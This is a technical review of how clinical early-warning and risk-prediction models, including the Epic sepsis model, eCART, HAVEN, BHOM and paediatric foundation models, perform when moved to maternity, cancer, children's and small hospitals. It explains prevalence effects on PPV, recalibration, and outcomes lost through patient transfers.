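An operation causes inflammation, so a patient who is recovering normally can have a fast heart rate and raised inflammatory markers. *Trustworthiness of a machine learning early warning model* (2025) describes a test of a score that the record system recalculated every 15 minutes on general wards. The score predicted a combined outcome of death, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or a visit from the rapid response team. Its AUROC was 0.869 for 35,937 medical admissions and 0.677 for 25,214 surgical ones.

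The outcome may explain part of the gap. One in five surgical admissions had an event, compared with one in 17 medical admissions. The surgical rate is high enough that some events may have been planned transfers after major surgery, which depend on the operation and not on any worsening in the patient's condition that a score could detect.

At Son Llàtzer, by contrast, BIAlert did better on surgical wards (0.945) than on other medical wards (0.880). BIAlert predicts only sepsis, which a team of specialists confirmed case by case, and its developers trained it on surgical patients from the same hospital. Surgical patients are evidently not always hard to rank, and the choice of outcome and the patients in the development data probably affect performance more than surgery itself.

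Results from general surgical wards are an imperfect guide to orthopaedic hospitals. These wards take emergencies as well as planned operations, whereas orthopaedic hospitals' patients are healthier and more alike, which tends to lower AUROC. The BIAlert comparison also leaves out heart and brain surgery, because Son Llàtzer offers neither. General sepsis studies that exclude psychiatric admissions, as the Mass General Brigham study did, are even less informative about psychiatric hospitals.

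### Maternity wards

Pregnancy and birth can raise the normal white cell count. At the University of Chicago, women on the maternity wards who did not deteriorate had a median count of 11,600 per microlitre, and a quarter of their results were above 14,800. SIRS treats any count above 12,000 as a possible sign of sepsis, so nearly half of these women's results would have met that criterion.

Obstetric warning scores use different cut-offs for this reason. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* compares three of them with three general scores in 19,611 women who moved from the labour unit to a maternity ward between 2008 and 2018. Forty-three women (0.2%) died or went to intensive care. The researchers applied one of the general scores, eCART, unchanged to the maternity patients, although it is a machine-learning model trained on medical and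 surgical ward patients.

| Score | Designed for | AUROC for death or intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | General wards | 0.86 |
| MEOWS | Obstetric patients | 0.74 |
| NEWS | General wards | 0.72 |
| MEWC | Obstetric patients | 0.71 |
| MEWS | General wards | 0.70 |
| MEWT | Obstetric patients | 0.65 |

The obstetric scores were not clearly better than the simple general ones, and eCART outperformed them all. eCART combines thousands of decision trees and uses laboratory results, age and earlier intensive care stays as well as vital signs. The other scores rely on a few fixed cut-offs, which work poorly here because the average vital signs and blood results of the women who deteriorated were mostly within normal limits. At a specificity of about 97%, eCART identified 41% of observations that preceded an event, compared with 34% for NEWS and 28% for MEWS.

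For new infections, eCART again had the highest AUROC of the six scores, at 0.77, but heart rate alone reached 0.79. The best score on a specialised ward can therefore predict no better than a single vital sign.

With only 43 events, all these figures are less certain than they look. The researchers calculated AUROC from every set of observations, so each woman contributed many data points, and the published interval for eCART (0.84 to 0.87) is probably too narrow. The records also lacked some components of the obstetric scores, such as a nurse's concern or a persistent headache in a woman with pre-eclampsia, so the scores were calculated without them. The study tested a new kind of patient at a general academic hospital with intensive care, and a separate maternity hospital could differ in many other ways.

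### Cancer wards and cancer hospitals

Chemotherapy lowers white cells and platelets and can cause fever without any infection. SIRS counts a fever and a white cell count below 4,000 as signs of sepsis. SOFA, a widely used score of organ failure, treats a low platelet count as a failure of blood clotting. A cancer patient can therefore score points on both through treatment alone. The scores can also miss a real infection, because a patient with few white cells may show little response to it. *In-hospital survival characteristics and predictive model for patients with malignant tumors* notes that infections look atypical in these patients and that SOFA's developers worked mainly with patients who did not have cancer. According to *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients*, validation studies often found that intensive care severity scores predicted too many or too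 few deaths in people with cancer.

Hu, Wong and colleagues (2016) made the earliest attempt at a machine-learning alternative on this subject. In *Prediction of Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Adult Patients with Hematologic Malignancies*, they trained a small neural network on vital signs and routine blood tests from a blood-cancer ward at the University of California, Los Angeles. Of 565 admissions, 43 ended in transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. The network reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for ViEWS, a general score.

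The study is of historical interest, but its comparison deserves little weight. The test group was a quarter of the admissions and can have contained only about a dozen events. Information about the outcome could also leak through the data, because the records of patients who stayed well ran up to discharge, while those of patients who deteriorated stopped four hours before the event. The hospital's data lacked three of the inputs to ViEWS, and the researchers gave the maximum points for these to every patient who deteriorated and none to anyone else. ViEWS should then have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so its AUROC of 0.69 is hard to explain.

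In *Deep Learning-Based Early Warning Score for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 19,739 cancer patients on the general wards of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, of whom 894 had a cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. They trained a neural network on five vital signs and the changes in them, and tested it on patients from a later year. Its AUROC was 0.90. For MEWS, the general score the hospital already used, they report AUROCs of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.59 at alert thresholds of 3, 4 and 5.

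The three AUROCs for MEWS, one for each threshold, suggest that the researchers reduced it to a yes-or-no alert, because the full score would have only one AUROC. This discards most of the score's ranking information, while the neural network kept its full range of scores. The hospital's emergency team had also been responding to automatic MEWS alerts since 2016, which may have prevented some of the events that MEWS predicted. The neural network is probably better than MEWS, but by a smaller margin than reported.

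Two other tests took place at dedicated cancer hospitals. In *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients*, Leung, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the Epic Deterioration Index in 1,987 hospital stays that led to intensive care transfer at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. They tested whether the last score before the transfer predicted death within 48 hours, which happened in 236 cases. In *NEWS, NEWS2, and qSOFA accuracy in predicting sepsis-related mortality*, Meireles, Moço and colleagues (2024) studied 365 episodes of fever with low white cells in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia at the Portuguese Oncology Institute in Porto.

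| Test | Site | Outcome | AUROC of general scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Ward in a general hospital | Intensive care or cardiac arrest | ViEWS 0.69 |
| Ko and colleagues | Wards in a general hospital | Unexpected intensive care or cardiac arrest | MEWS 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Leung and colleagues | Cancer hospital | Death within 48 hours of transfer to intensive care | Epic index 0.66, SOFA 0.62 |
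| Meireles and colleagues | Cancer hospital | Death from sepsis | NEWS 0.86, qSOFA 0.81 |
| Meireles and colleagues | Cancer hospital | Admission to intensive care | NEWS 0.93, qSOFA 0.88 |

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the Epic index across 542,983 encounters, and the index performed worse than this in Houston. Epic built it to identify which ward patients will deteriorate, but every patient in the Houston study had already deteriorated enough to need intensive care. Such patients are much more alike than the patients on a whole ward, so their risks are harder to tell apart. The Houston study does show that doctors should not use the index to decide who is too ill to benefit from intensive care. At a threshold of 55, the index flagged about 970 patients, and 174 of them (17.9%) died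 within 48 hours. Of the patients below the threshold, 94% survived that long, only slightly more than the 88% for the whole group.

The Porto results overstate how well the scores work for a different reason. The researchers calculated each score on the patient's worst day, which they identified with hindsight. A nurse using NEWS on the ward would have to act on earlier and less extreme values. The study also had only 16 deaths from sepsis. Even so, the result is plausible, because NEWS uses vital signs and not the blood counts that chemotherapy disturbs. The Epic index often uses white cell and platelet counts, but the two studies differ too much to show whether this explains any of the difference in their results.

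*Development and Validation of a Prognostic Risk Score for Patients With Cancer* presents a score for cancer patients who came to emergency departments with fever and low white cells. The score combines diastolic blood pressure and oxygen saturation with seven blood results, including sodium, bilirubin and the neutrophil count. It had a better AUROC and sensitivity than MASCC, the established score for these patients, and its AUROC was similar in an external validation. The evidence for it is therefore stronger than for the neural networks from Los Angeles and Seoul, which were each tested only at the hospital that built them.

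### Children's hospitals

A resting heart rate of 130 beats per minute is normal for a baby but alarming in an adult, and normal breathing rates and several blood results also change with age. Chanci, Abed and colleagues (2026) point out in *PedsFM* that many models sort each measurement into bands based on the whole patient population, which obscures these differences, and that adult models lose accuracy in children. Children's doctors also define sepsis differently, so a model trained on adult cases predicts a different outcome. In *Predicting pediatric sepsis*, Joseph and Kaplan (2025) describe the Phoenix criteria, a recent definition of sepsis for children that identifies those at risk of dying from infection. They add that the criteria are not a screening tool and that models based on them still need external validation.

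The most detailed test of an imported model at a children's hospital involves a foundation model, which learns general patterns from unlabelled records and then serves as the base for many different predictions. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids). Stanford researchers had trained it on the records of 2.57 million patients to predict the next code, such as a diagnosis, drug or test. The model condensed each child's record into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression trained on SickKids patients estimated a risk from the list. Because SickKids imported only the first step, the study is not an external validation of a finished model.

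The team predicted eight outcomes for 37,960 inpatients with a median age of seven, excluding newborns under 28 days old. Predictions used everything in the record up to midnight on the day of admission, or on the day of discharge for readmission. The main comparison was with a gradient boosting model trained from scratch on SickKids data, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The team also continued the Stanford model's original training on unlabelled SickKids records (continued pretraining) and trained a foundation model of the same design entirely on SickKids records.

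| Outcome | Share of inpatients | Local gradient boosting | Stanford model as it was | Stanford model with continued pretraining | Local foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.6% | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 16.1% | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 6.0% | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| Low blood sugar | 1.2% | 0.880 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
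| Low sodium | 0.2% | 0.783 | 0.925 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| High potassium | 0.9% | 0.749 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| Low platelets | 1.9% | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| Severe anaemia | 2.9% | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| Mean AUROC | | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.90 |

Without further training, the Stanford model's average lead over gradient boosting was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Most of that lead came from predicting low sodium, which affected only 92 children. Excluding low sodium, the Stanford model averaged 0.874 and gradient boosting 0.863. After continued pretraining, the Stanford model's lead was significant (p = 0.002), and it still led when low sodium was excluded, at 0.893 against 0.863. Gradient boosting remained the best method for predicting long stays, which may depend more on local practice than on a child's physiology.

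After continued pretraining, the imported model needed only 128 labelled examples per outcome, less than 1% of the total, to match the average AUROC of gradient boosting trained on all the labelled data. Half of those 128 examples had the outcome, and rare outcomes take time to collect. At SickKids, 64 deaths correspond to about 11,000 admissions. This result also depended on a large store of unlabelled records, and the researchers tuned each model on a full-sized validation set that a smaller hospital might not have.

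Continued pretraining of the Stanford model on 10% of SickKids patients worked about as well as training a foundation model from scratch on all of the roughly 1.6 million patients. When the team cut the local data to 1% or less, the Stanford model did better than a locally trained foundation model even without continued pretraining. It did so even though its vocabulary lacked many of the codes in SickKids records, which meant it processed only about half as many coded events as a local foundation model.

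The Stanford data included a children's hospital, which makes the test at SickKids easier than it would be for a model trained at an adult hospital. Guo and colleagues also tested a foundation model trained on about 290,000 patients from an adult hospital in Boston. Its AUROC at SickKids averaged 0.85 across the eight outcomes, about the same as gradient boosting, and 0.89 after continued pretraining. The Stanford model was significantly better both before and after continued pretraining. This may be because its training data included children or because it was trained on almost nine times as many patients.

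In *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models*, Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a foundation model trained on adult inpatients could do at least as well for children as logistic regression trained on children. It did, with an average AUROC of 0.90 against 0.87, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*. Adult records therefore seem to contain much that is useful for children, provided that the final prediction step is trained on data from local children. Neither this study nor the one at SickKids supports using a finished adult model on children unchanged.

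Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, tested the opposite direction by applying a SickKids foundation model to the adult hospital in Boston. Although the team had translated both hospitals' records into the same standard coding system, the model discarded 69% of the adult events, because each of its codes combined a test with a range of values and many of the combinations never occurred at SickKids. Its average AUROC over 36 outcomes was 0.810, compared with 0.848 for a model trained in Boston. A second version read a written description of each event and placed numerical results relative to the local normal range where one was available. It discarded nothing, but its AUROC of 0.823 recovered only about a third of the difference, so unfamiliar codes were evidently not the only obstacle.

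Researchers have recently begun to build foundation models for children. Chanci and colleagues cite a review that found 53 foundation models for hospital records by 2025, none trained specifically on children. The SickKids model of 2023 served only as a comparison. *TEDDY* (2026) describes a children's model trained on the diagnoses of 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital. Chanci and colleagues built their model from 65,228 stays that included intensive care at three US hospitals. It keeps vital signs and laboratory results as exact numbers instead of sorting them into bands. Without any training on specific outcomes, it predicted four kinds of abnormal laboratory result better than a model trained for each one. The test patients came from the same three hospitals, so its accuracy at other children's hospitals is unknown.

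## Rare outcomes and false alarms at small hospitals

Unlike cancer wards and children's hospitals, small general hospitals may treat patients much like those in the development data, but a smaller share of them have the outcome. Even if a model detects the same share of patients with the outcome and wrongly flags the same share of those without it, it can produce far more false alarms for every correct alert.

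### How prevalence determines PPV

As a share of all patients, correct flags amount to sensitivity × prevalence and wrong flags to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is therefore:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The formula closely matches a result for the Epic sepsis model. At Oregon Health & Science University, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases had a specificity of 88%, and 6.4% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. From these figures, the formula gives a PPV of 25.5%, and Wong and colleagues measured 26%. The table below applies the same sensitivity and specificity to two lower prevalences, those of the academic centres and the critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

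| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 3.9% | Prevalence 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 390 | 90 |
| Correctly flagged | 234 | 54 |
| Missed | 156 | 36 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,153 | 1,189 |
| PPV | 16.9%, or one alert in 6 | 4.3%, or one alert in 23 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because more than 96% of patients at both hospitals lack sepsis. Staff at the low-prevalence hospital would check almost as many flagged patients (1,243 instead of 1,387) but find fewer than a quarter as many sepsis cases.

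The relationship is simpler in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds that an alert is correct = prevalence odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio of an alert, and it is 5 in this example. An alert at 0.9% prevalence would need a ratio of about 22 to be as likely to be correct as an alert with a ratio of 5 at 3.9% prevalence. At a sensitivity of 60%, that requires a specificity of 97.3%.

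When an outcome is rare, the absence of an alert also looks more reassuring than it is. In the example, 99.6% of unflagged patients at the low-prevalence hospital do not have sepsis, but neither do 99.1% of all its patients. Not being flagged therefore lowers a patient's estimated risk of sepsis only from 0.9% to 0.4%.

### When healthier patients offset the rarity

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next, but they often don't. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, specificity at 60% sensitivity ranged from 83% at Michigan to 96% at MetroHealth. MetroHealth had fewer than half as many sepsis cases per 100 encounters as Michigan (1.8 against 4.1, after exclusions), but its PPV was higher (20% against 13%) because its false-alarm rate was about a quarter of Michigan's.

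The Lyons team suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals, the University of Michigan reported. This depends on false alarms becoming rarer at least as fast as sepsis does.

The results by age near Boston show the same effect within one hospital system, along with its drawback. Tuttle and colleagues applied a single threshold of 25 to everyone. Among patients under 34, only 0.7% of stays involved sepsis, but PPV was 22.9% because the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the stays without sepsis. Among patients over 69, sepsis was ten times as common, but PPV was only 13.7% because the model wrongly flagged about a third of the stays without it. But the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. A small hospital with young, healthy patients might therefore see few false alarms but miss most of its cases,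 while one with many elderly patients would likely see many more false alarms.

### Sepsis alerts at two critical access hospitals

The most direct evidence on very small hospitals comes from Dutta and colleagues, who ran the Epic sepsis model silently at all nine Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024 and analysed 198,494 encounters. The results below use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. The team had trained the model on this definition.

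| Hospital type | Encounters | Sepsis cases | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (2 hospitals) | 85,513 | 3,354 | 3.9% | 0.88 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Community (5 hospitals) | 101,766 | 2,376 | 2.3% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 10 |
| Critical access (2 hospitals) | 11,215 | 102 | 0.9% | 0.89 | 0.12 | 13 |

The model ranked patients about equally well at all three types of hospital. AUPRC was lowest at the critical access hospitals, but there it was about 13 times the prevalence (the AUPRC expected from random guessing), the highest ratio of the three.

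This ratio doesn't show that the model works better at small hospitals, because it can be higher just because the outcome is rarer. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model ranks patients equally well in two groups, but 50% of patients have the outcome in one group and 5% in the other. The AUPRC is 0.918 in the first group and 0.463 in the second, but dividing by prevalence gives 1.8 for the first and 9.3 for the second. The ratio also can't exceed one divided by the prevalence, which is about 25 at the academic centres and 110 at the critical access hospitals.

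According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is desirable in some contexts but not in others. For a nurse answering alerts, the uncorrected 0.12 is more relevant because it reflects how many flagged patients have sepsis.

The study did not include a separate PPV for each type of hospital, but the formula gives an estimate. Across the whole system, PPV was 20% at a sensitivity of 60%, which implies a specificity of about 93%. If sensitivity and specificity were the same at the critical access hospitals, PPV there would be about 7%, or one correct alert in 14. Each hospital would have an average of two or three patients flagged a day, and one of them would be septic every five or six days.

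Sepsis is even rarer under the stricter surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure. By that definition, the critical access hospitals had 31 cases, a prevalence of 0.3%, compared with 2.8% at the academic centres. AUROC was higher at the small hospitals (0.89 against 0.82), but AUPRC was only 0.03, compared with 0.12. Some of the rarity may come from the definition, because patients whom a small hospital transfers within hours may leave before they meet it.

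### Limits of the Mass General Brigham evidence

These results cannot show how the model would perform at a small hospital outside the system, because the team trained it on about 250,000 of the system's encounters and matched its inputs to the system's records. An independent rural hospital that bought the model would have neither advantage unless it trained the model on its own patients.

The small hospitals also had few cases. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.86 to 0.92 for AUROC and 0.09 to 0.18 for AUPRC. Pooling the two hospitals could hide a large difference between them.

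Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home made up 68.1% of all encounters. Many of these patients were easy to rank, which raised the overall AUROC.

| Type of encounter | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit without admission | 0.3% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Admission after a planned operation | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Direct admission | 10.2% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
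| Admission from the emergency department | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |

AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis cases. The study did not report this figure for the critical access hospitals alone. Their overall AUROC of 0.89 probably depends heavily on patients who went home, so it is weak evidence of how well the model ranks the few patients they admit.

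An earlier study avoids two of these problems, because it used data only from admitted patients and tested its model at hospitals that had supplied no training data. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) trained a model at Duke University's large academic hospital to predict in-hospital death, then tested it at two community hospitals.

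| Hospital, March to August 2018 | Admissions | Deaths in hospital | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (development hospital) | 16,122 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Community hospital B | 6,586 | 1.8% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Community hospital C | 4,086 | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Hospital B had the highest AUPRC despite having the lowest mortality, because the model ranked its patients better. Modest differences in prevalence can therefore affect AUPRC less than differences in how well the model ranks patients. But hospitals B and C recorded only 119 and 84 deaths, and their confidence intervals for AUPRC overlap. Both hospitals also belong to Duke's own health system and are much larger than a critical access hospital.

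### Ways to reduce false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, but the model then misses more deaths. At a threshold of 4% predicted risk, Brajer and colleagues' model would produce about 12 alerts per 100 admissions, 1.5 of them correct, and catch 61% of the deaths. At a threshold of 25%, it would produce about 1.5 alerts per 100 admissions, 41% of them correct, and catch only 26% of the deaths. In some models, raising the threshold improves PPV only up to a point. In the Mass General Brigham study, PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

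Hospitals can also mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC for hourly predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis mute the alerts that would have come closer to its onset. Wong and colleagues simulated the same rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low.

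Another option is to score only higher-risk patients. Dutta and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, separately for all encounters and for patients admitted from the emergency department. PPV was 11.4% for all encounters and 19.5% for admitted patients, although the model ranked admitted patients less accurately. A larger share of admitted patients also reached the threshold, 35.7% compared with 21.2% of all encounters. Waiting for admission also delays the first score. Near Boston, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a small hospital that turned off the model in its emergency department could lose the most important warnings.

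### Correcting predicted risks for a lower prevalence

For models that predict a probability, a change in prevalence also affects calibration. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the outcome equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio for the patient's findings, which is how much more common those findings are in people with the outcome than in people without it. If a new hospital differs only in prevalence, the likelihood ratios stay the same and the correction is a single multiplication:

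corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

For a model developed at 3.9% prevalence and used at 0.9%, the odds multiplier is 0.0091 / 0.0406, or 0.22. Correction lowers a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 0.111) to 2.4% (odds of 0.025), and a predicted risk of 50% to 18%. In logistic regression, this correction adds ln(0.22), about −1.5, to the model's intercept. Every patient's linear predictor moves by the same amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC do not change.

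Without the correction, a hospital that acts on predicted risks of 10% or more would be acting on true risks as low as 2.4%. With the correction and the same 10% threshold, it would flag only patients whose uncorrected prediction was at least 33%. The hospital would have fewer false alarms and miss more cases, but staff would know what level of risk the threshold represents.

This correction does not work directly on the Epic sepsis score because the score is not a probability. When Dutta and colleagues divided the score by 100 and treated the result as a probability, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was five percentage points, more than the overall sepsis rate of 2.9%.

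The correction also assumes that the hospitals differ only in prevalence. That fits van Amsterdam's diagnostic case, in which the disease causes the findings. But if deaths are rarer at a small hospital because its patients are younger, a model that includes age will already predict lower risks, and multiplying the odds by 0.22 would make the predictions far too low. A hospital should therefore compare the number of events the model predicts for its own patients with the number that occurred, rather than relying only on the difference in prevalence from the development hospital.

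### The BHOM model at a second hospital group

The Biochemistry and Haematology Outcome Model (BHOM) is a logistic regression that predicts death in hospital from age, sex, type of admission and routine blood tests. Its developers built it using data from 9,497 patients discharged from Portsmouth Hospital in 2001, of whom 8.7% died. *Using routine blood test results to predict the risk of death* (Faisal, Howes and colleagues, 2017) tested the model on 24,696 emergency medical patients at the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole hospital group in 2014. Mortality in this group was 4.7%, although the average age was almost the same as in the Portsmouth group.

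The researchers adjusted the constant by trial and error until the model predicted the right number of deaths. The constant went from −10.192 to −11.3235, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by 0.32. The ratio of the two mortality rates, converted to odds, would have given a multiplier of 0.52 and left the predicted odds about 60% too high.

The study's data suggest two reasons for the gap. Average albumin, a blood protein, was 34.0 grams per litre in Lincolnshire and 39.7 in Portsmouth. BHOM predicts a higher risk of death when albumin is low, so this difference alone raised the predicted odds of death in Lincolnshire by about 30%, even though mortality was lower there. Portsmouth's patients also included planned admissions, for whom the model predicts almost no deaths. Mortality among its emergency patients must therefore have been higher than 8.7%, so the true difference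 between the hospitals is larger than the difference in their overall rates.

After the adjustment, BHOM ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and its calibration slope was 0.99, close to the ideal of 1. But predicted and actual deaths still differed within risk groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 16,804 | 286 | 229 |
| 5% to 15% | 6,609 | 558 | 628 |
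| 15% to 50% | 1,217 | 266 | 271 |
| 50% or more | 66 | 49 | 31 |

The model predicted too many deaths at both ends of the range and too few between 5% and 15%. Changing the constant moves every prediction in the same direction, so it cannot correct both errors. Correcting both would require changing more of the model.

Among the lowest-risk patients, the model predicted an average mortality of 1.7% and 1.4% died, a gap that would rarely affect a decision. Among the 66 patients at highest risk, it predicted that 75% would die and 47% did. That gap could influence a decision about intensive treatment, and Faisal and colleagues suggest capping predictions at 50%. The 13 years between the two sets of data may explain some of the errors, since treatment and laboratory methods change over time.

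A small hospital with 1,000 emergency admissions a year and the same mortality would record about 47 deaths, enough to set the baseline odds to within about 30% in either direction. But it would see only about three patients a year with a predicted risk of 50% or more, too few to reveal an error like the one in Lincolnshire.

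## Outcomes at hospitals that have no intensive care unit

Faisal and colleagues checked a model against local deaths in Lincolnshire. This works only if a hospital knows which of its patients died, and a hospital without an intensive care unit may never learn whether the patients it transfers survived. Most models of clinical deterioration also predict a move to intensive care, which cannot happen within such a hospital.

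### The event that deterioration models predict

Churpek and colleagues developed eCARTv5 at seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states. It predicts whether a ward patient will die on the ward or move directly from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. In the prospective part of the test, 7,303 hospital stays included such an event, and 6,143 of them included a move to intensive care. These moves, about five in six of the events, could not happen at a hospital without an intensive care unit.

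HAVEN, a British model, depends on intensive care almost as heavily. It predicts cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care. In *Detecting Deteriorating Patients in the Hospital*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2021) trained it at a large general hospital in Portsmouth and tested it there and at three hospitals in Oxford. They excluded other deaths because most deaths in hospital are not avoidable and the model was meant to find patients whom treatment could save. Unplanned intensive care admissions made up 81% of the events in the test. HAVEN's AUROC over 24 hours was 0.921 for those admissions and 0.807 for cardiac arrest, the only part of the outcome that a hospital without intensive care could record.

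Illness is also only one of the reasons clinicians move a patient to intensive care. A review cited by Pimentel and colleagues found that clinicians' experience, their view of the likely benefit and the number of free beds all affect admission. One of the Oxford hospitals, a cancer and kidney transplant centre, routinely sent stable patients to intensive care after certain operations and coded these admissions as unplanned. HAVEN performed markedly worse there when the team counted admissions that followed surgery. Decisions to limit treatment matter too. Patients over 80 were on average less likely to have a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care, although they were hardly healthier. A model trained on such data may underestimate the risk to very old patients, who fill many beds in small rural hospitals.

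### One patient's path through a small hospital

A 78-year-old woman with pneumonia might be stable at 6 p.m. on the ward of a 15-bed hospital without intensive care. By 10 p.m. she is breathing 28 times a minute and needs more oxygen, and her deterioration score passes the alert threshold. The nurse calls the doctor, who examines her, changes her treatment and phones the regional hospital for a bed. An ambulance collects her at 2:30 a.m. The regional hospital admits her straight to intensive care, where she either dies four days later or recovers and goes home.

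The alert was correct and gave the staff more than four hours to act. But the small hospital's record ends with her discharge to another acute hospital, whether she lives or dies. Churpek and colleagues identified deaths from how each stay ended and counted only direct moves from a ward to intensive care. Under their definition, she had no event, so every high score she had that evening is a false alarm. HAVEN's definition gives the same result, because she had no cardiac arrest and the small hospital has no intensive care unit to admit her to.

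The regional hospital's data may not include the event either. The eCARTv5 study excluded patients who never spent time on a general ward, so a patient who was transferred straight to intensive care and died there would not appear in it. If she recovered and moved to a ward, she would be counted as having had no event, unless she got worse again.

### Effects on measured performance and retraining

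Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients and 50 of them deteriorate. Ten die on the ward and 40 (80%) leave by ambulance, a proportion close to the share of HAVEN's events that were intensive care admissions. Suppose also that the model scores the two groups alike, with an AUROC of 0.85, and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at the chosen threshold.

| | All deterioration counted | Transfers counted as non-events |
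|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event | 50 | 10 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 1% |
| Flagged patients | 125 | 125 |
| Flagged patients with an event | 30 | 6 |
| PPV | 24% | 4.8% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The model and its alerts are the same in both columns, but PPV falls by four-fifths. AUROC barely changes, because the 40 mislabelled patients are only 4% of those without a recorded event. A hospital could see a reassuring AUROC but still conclude that nearly all its alerts are false, when one in four is correct.

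In practice, AUROC could change more than this, in either direction. Many patients who die on the ward of a small hospital stay there because they, their family and the staff have decided against intensive care. If they are visibly frail and ill, their deaths are easy to predict, and a high AUROC would mean only that the model recognises dying patients. Other ward deaths are sudden and unexpected, which may be why HAVEN predicted cardiac arrests less well. Staff had already moved many of the visibly worsening patients to intensive care, and transfers to another hospital similarly change which patients remain.

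Retraining the model on the local record would make its predictions worse. In the example, the recorded odds of an event are about a fifth of the true odds (10 to 990 instead of 50 to 950). Correcting the model's constant to fit the record would lower a predicted risk of 30% to about 8%, and the model would then look well calibrated because the hospital would be checking it against the same faulty record. Refitting the weights could do more harm. If doctors transfer nearly everyone who needs a lot of oxygen, few such patients die on the ward, and the refitted model may assign a lower risk to patients who need more oxygen. The 1997 pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma for much the same reason.

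### Unknown outcomes in the English trauma registry

Few studies have measured the effect of lost outcomes. In one large study, *Handling missing data in large healthcare dataset* (2016), Mirkes, Coats and colleagues analysed 165,559 injured patients from the Trauma Audit and Research Network, which collects records from more than 200 hospitals, most of them in England and Wales. Of these patients, 10,537 died within 30 days at a hospital in the network, and 19,289 (11.7%) had unknown outcomes because they left within 30 days for a hospital or other destination outside it.

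The death rate is 7.20% if patients with unknown outcomes are left out and 6.36% if they are all assumed to have survived. In a registry of this size, the difference amounts to nearly 1,400 deaths. The missing patients also differed from the rest in injury severity. About 63% of patients with the mildest injuries left the network, compared with 8% of those with moderately severe injuries and 18% of those with the second-highest severity grade.

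To estimate the missing deaths, the researchers treated each day in hospital as two lotteries. In the first, a patient dies, recovers or stays in hospital. In the second, a patient who is still in hospital either stays in the network or leaves it. The chances depend on the number of days since the injury and on its severity. For each severity group, the daily risk of death is the number who die that day divided by the number still in the network's hospitals, and the daily chance of recovery is calculated in the same way. The risk of dying within 30 days is then

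risk = d₁ + d₂(1 − r₁ − d₁) + d₃(1 − r₁ − d₁)(1 − r₂ − d₂) + …

where d is the daily risk of death and r the daily chance of recovery. The transfers drop out of the formula, which works as if patients who left had faced the same daily risks as patients who stayed. For example, say that 100 patients arrive, and on the first day 4 die, 6 recover and 10 are sent elsewhere. On the second day, 4 of the remaining 80 die. The two-day risk is 4% + 5% × 0.90, or 8.5%. Leaving out the transferred patients would give 8.9%, and assuming that they survived would give 8.0%.

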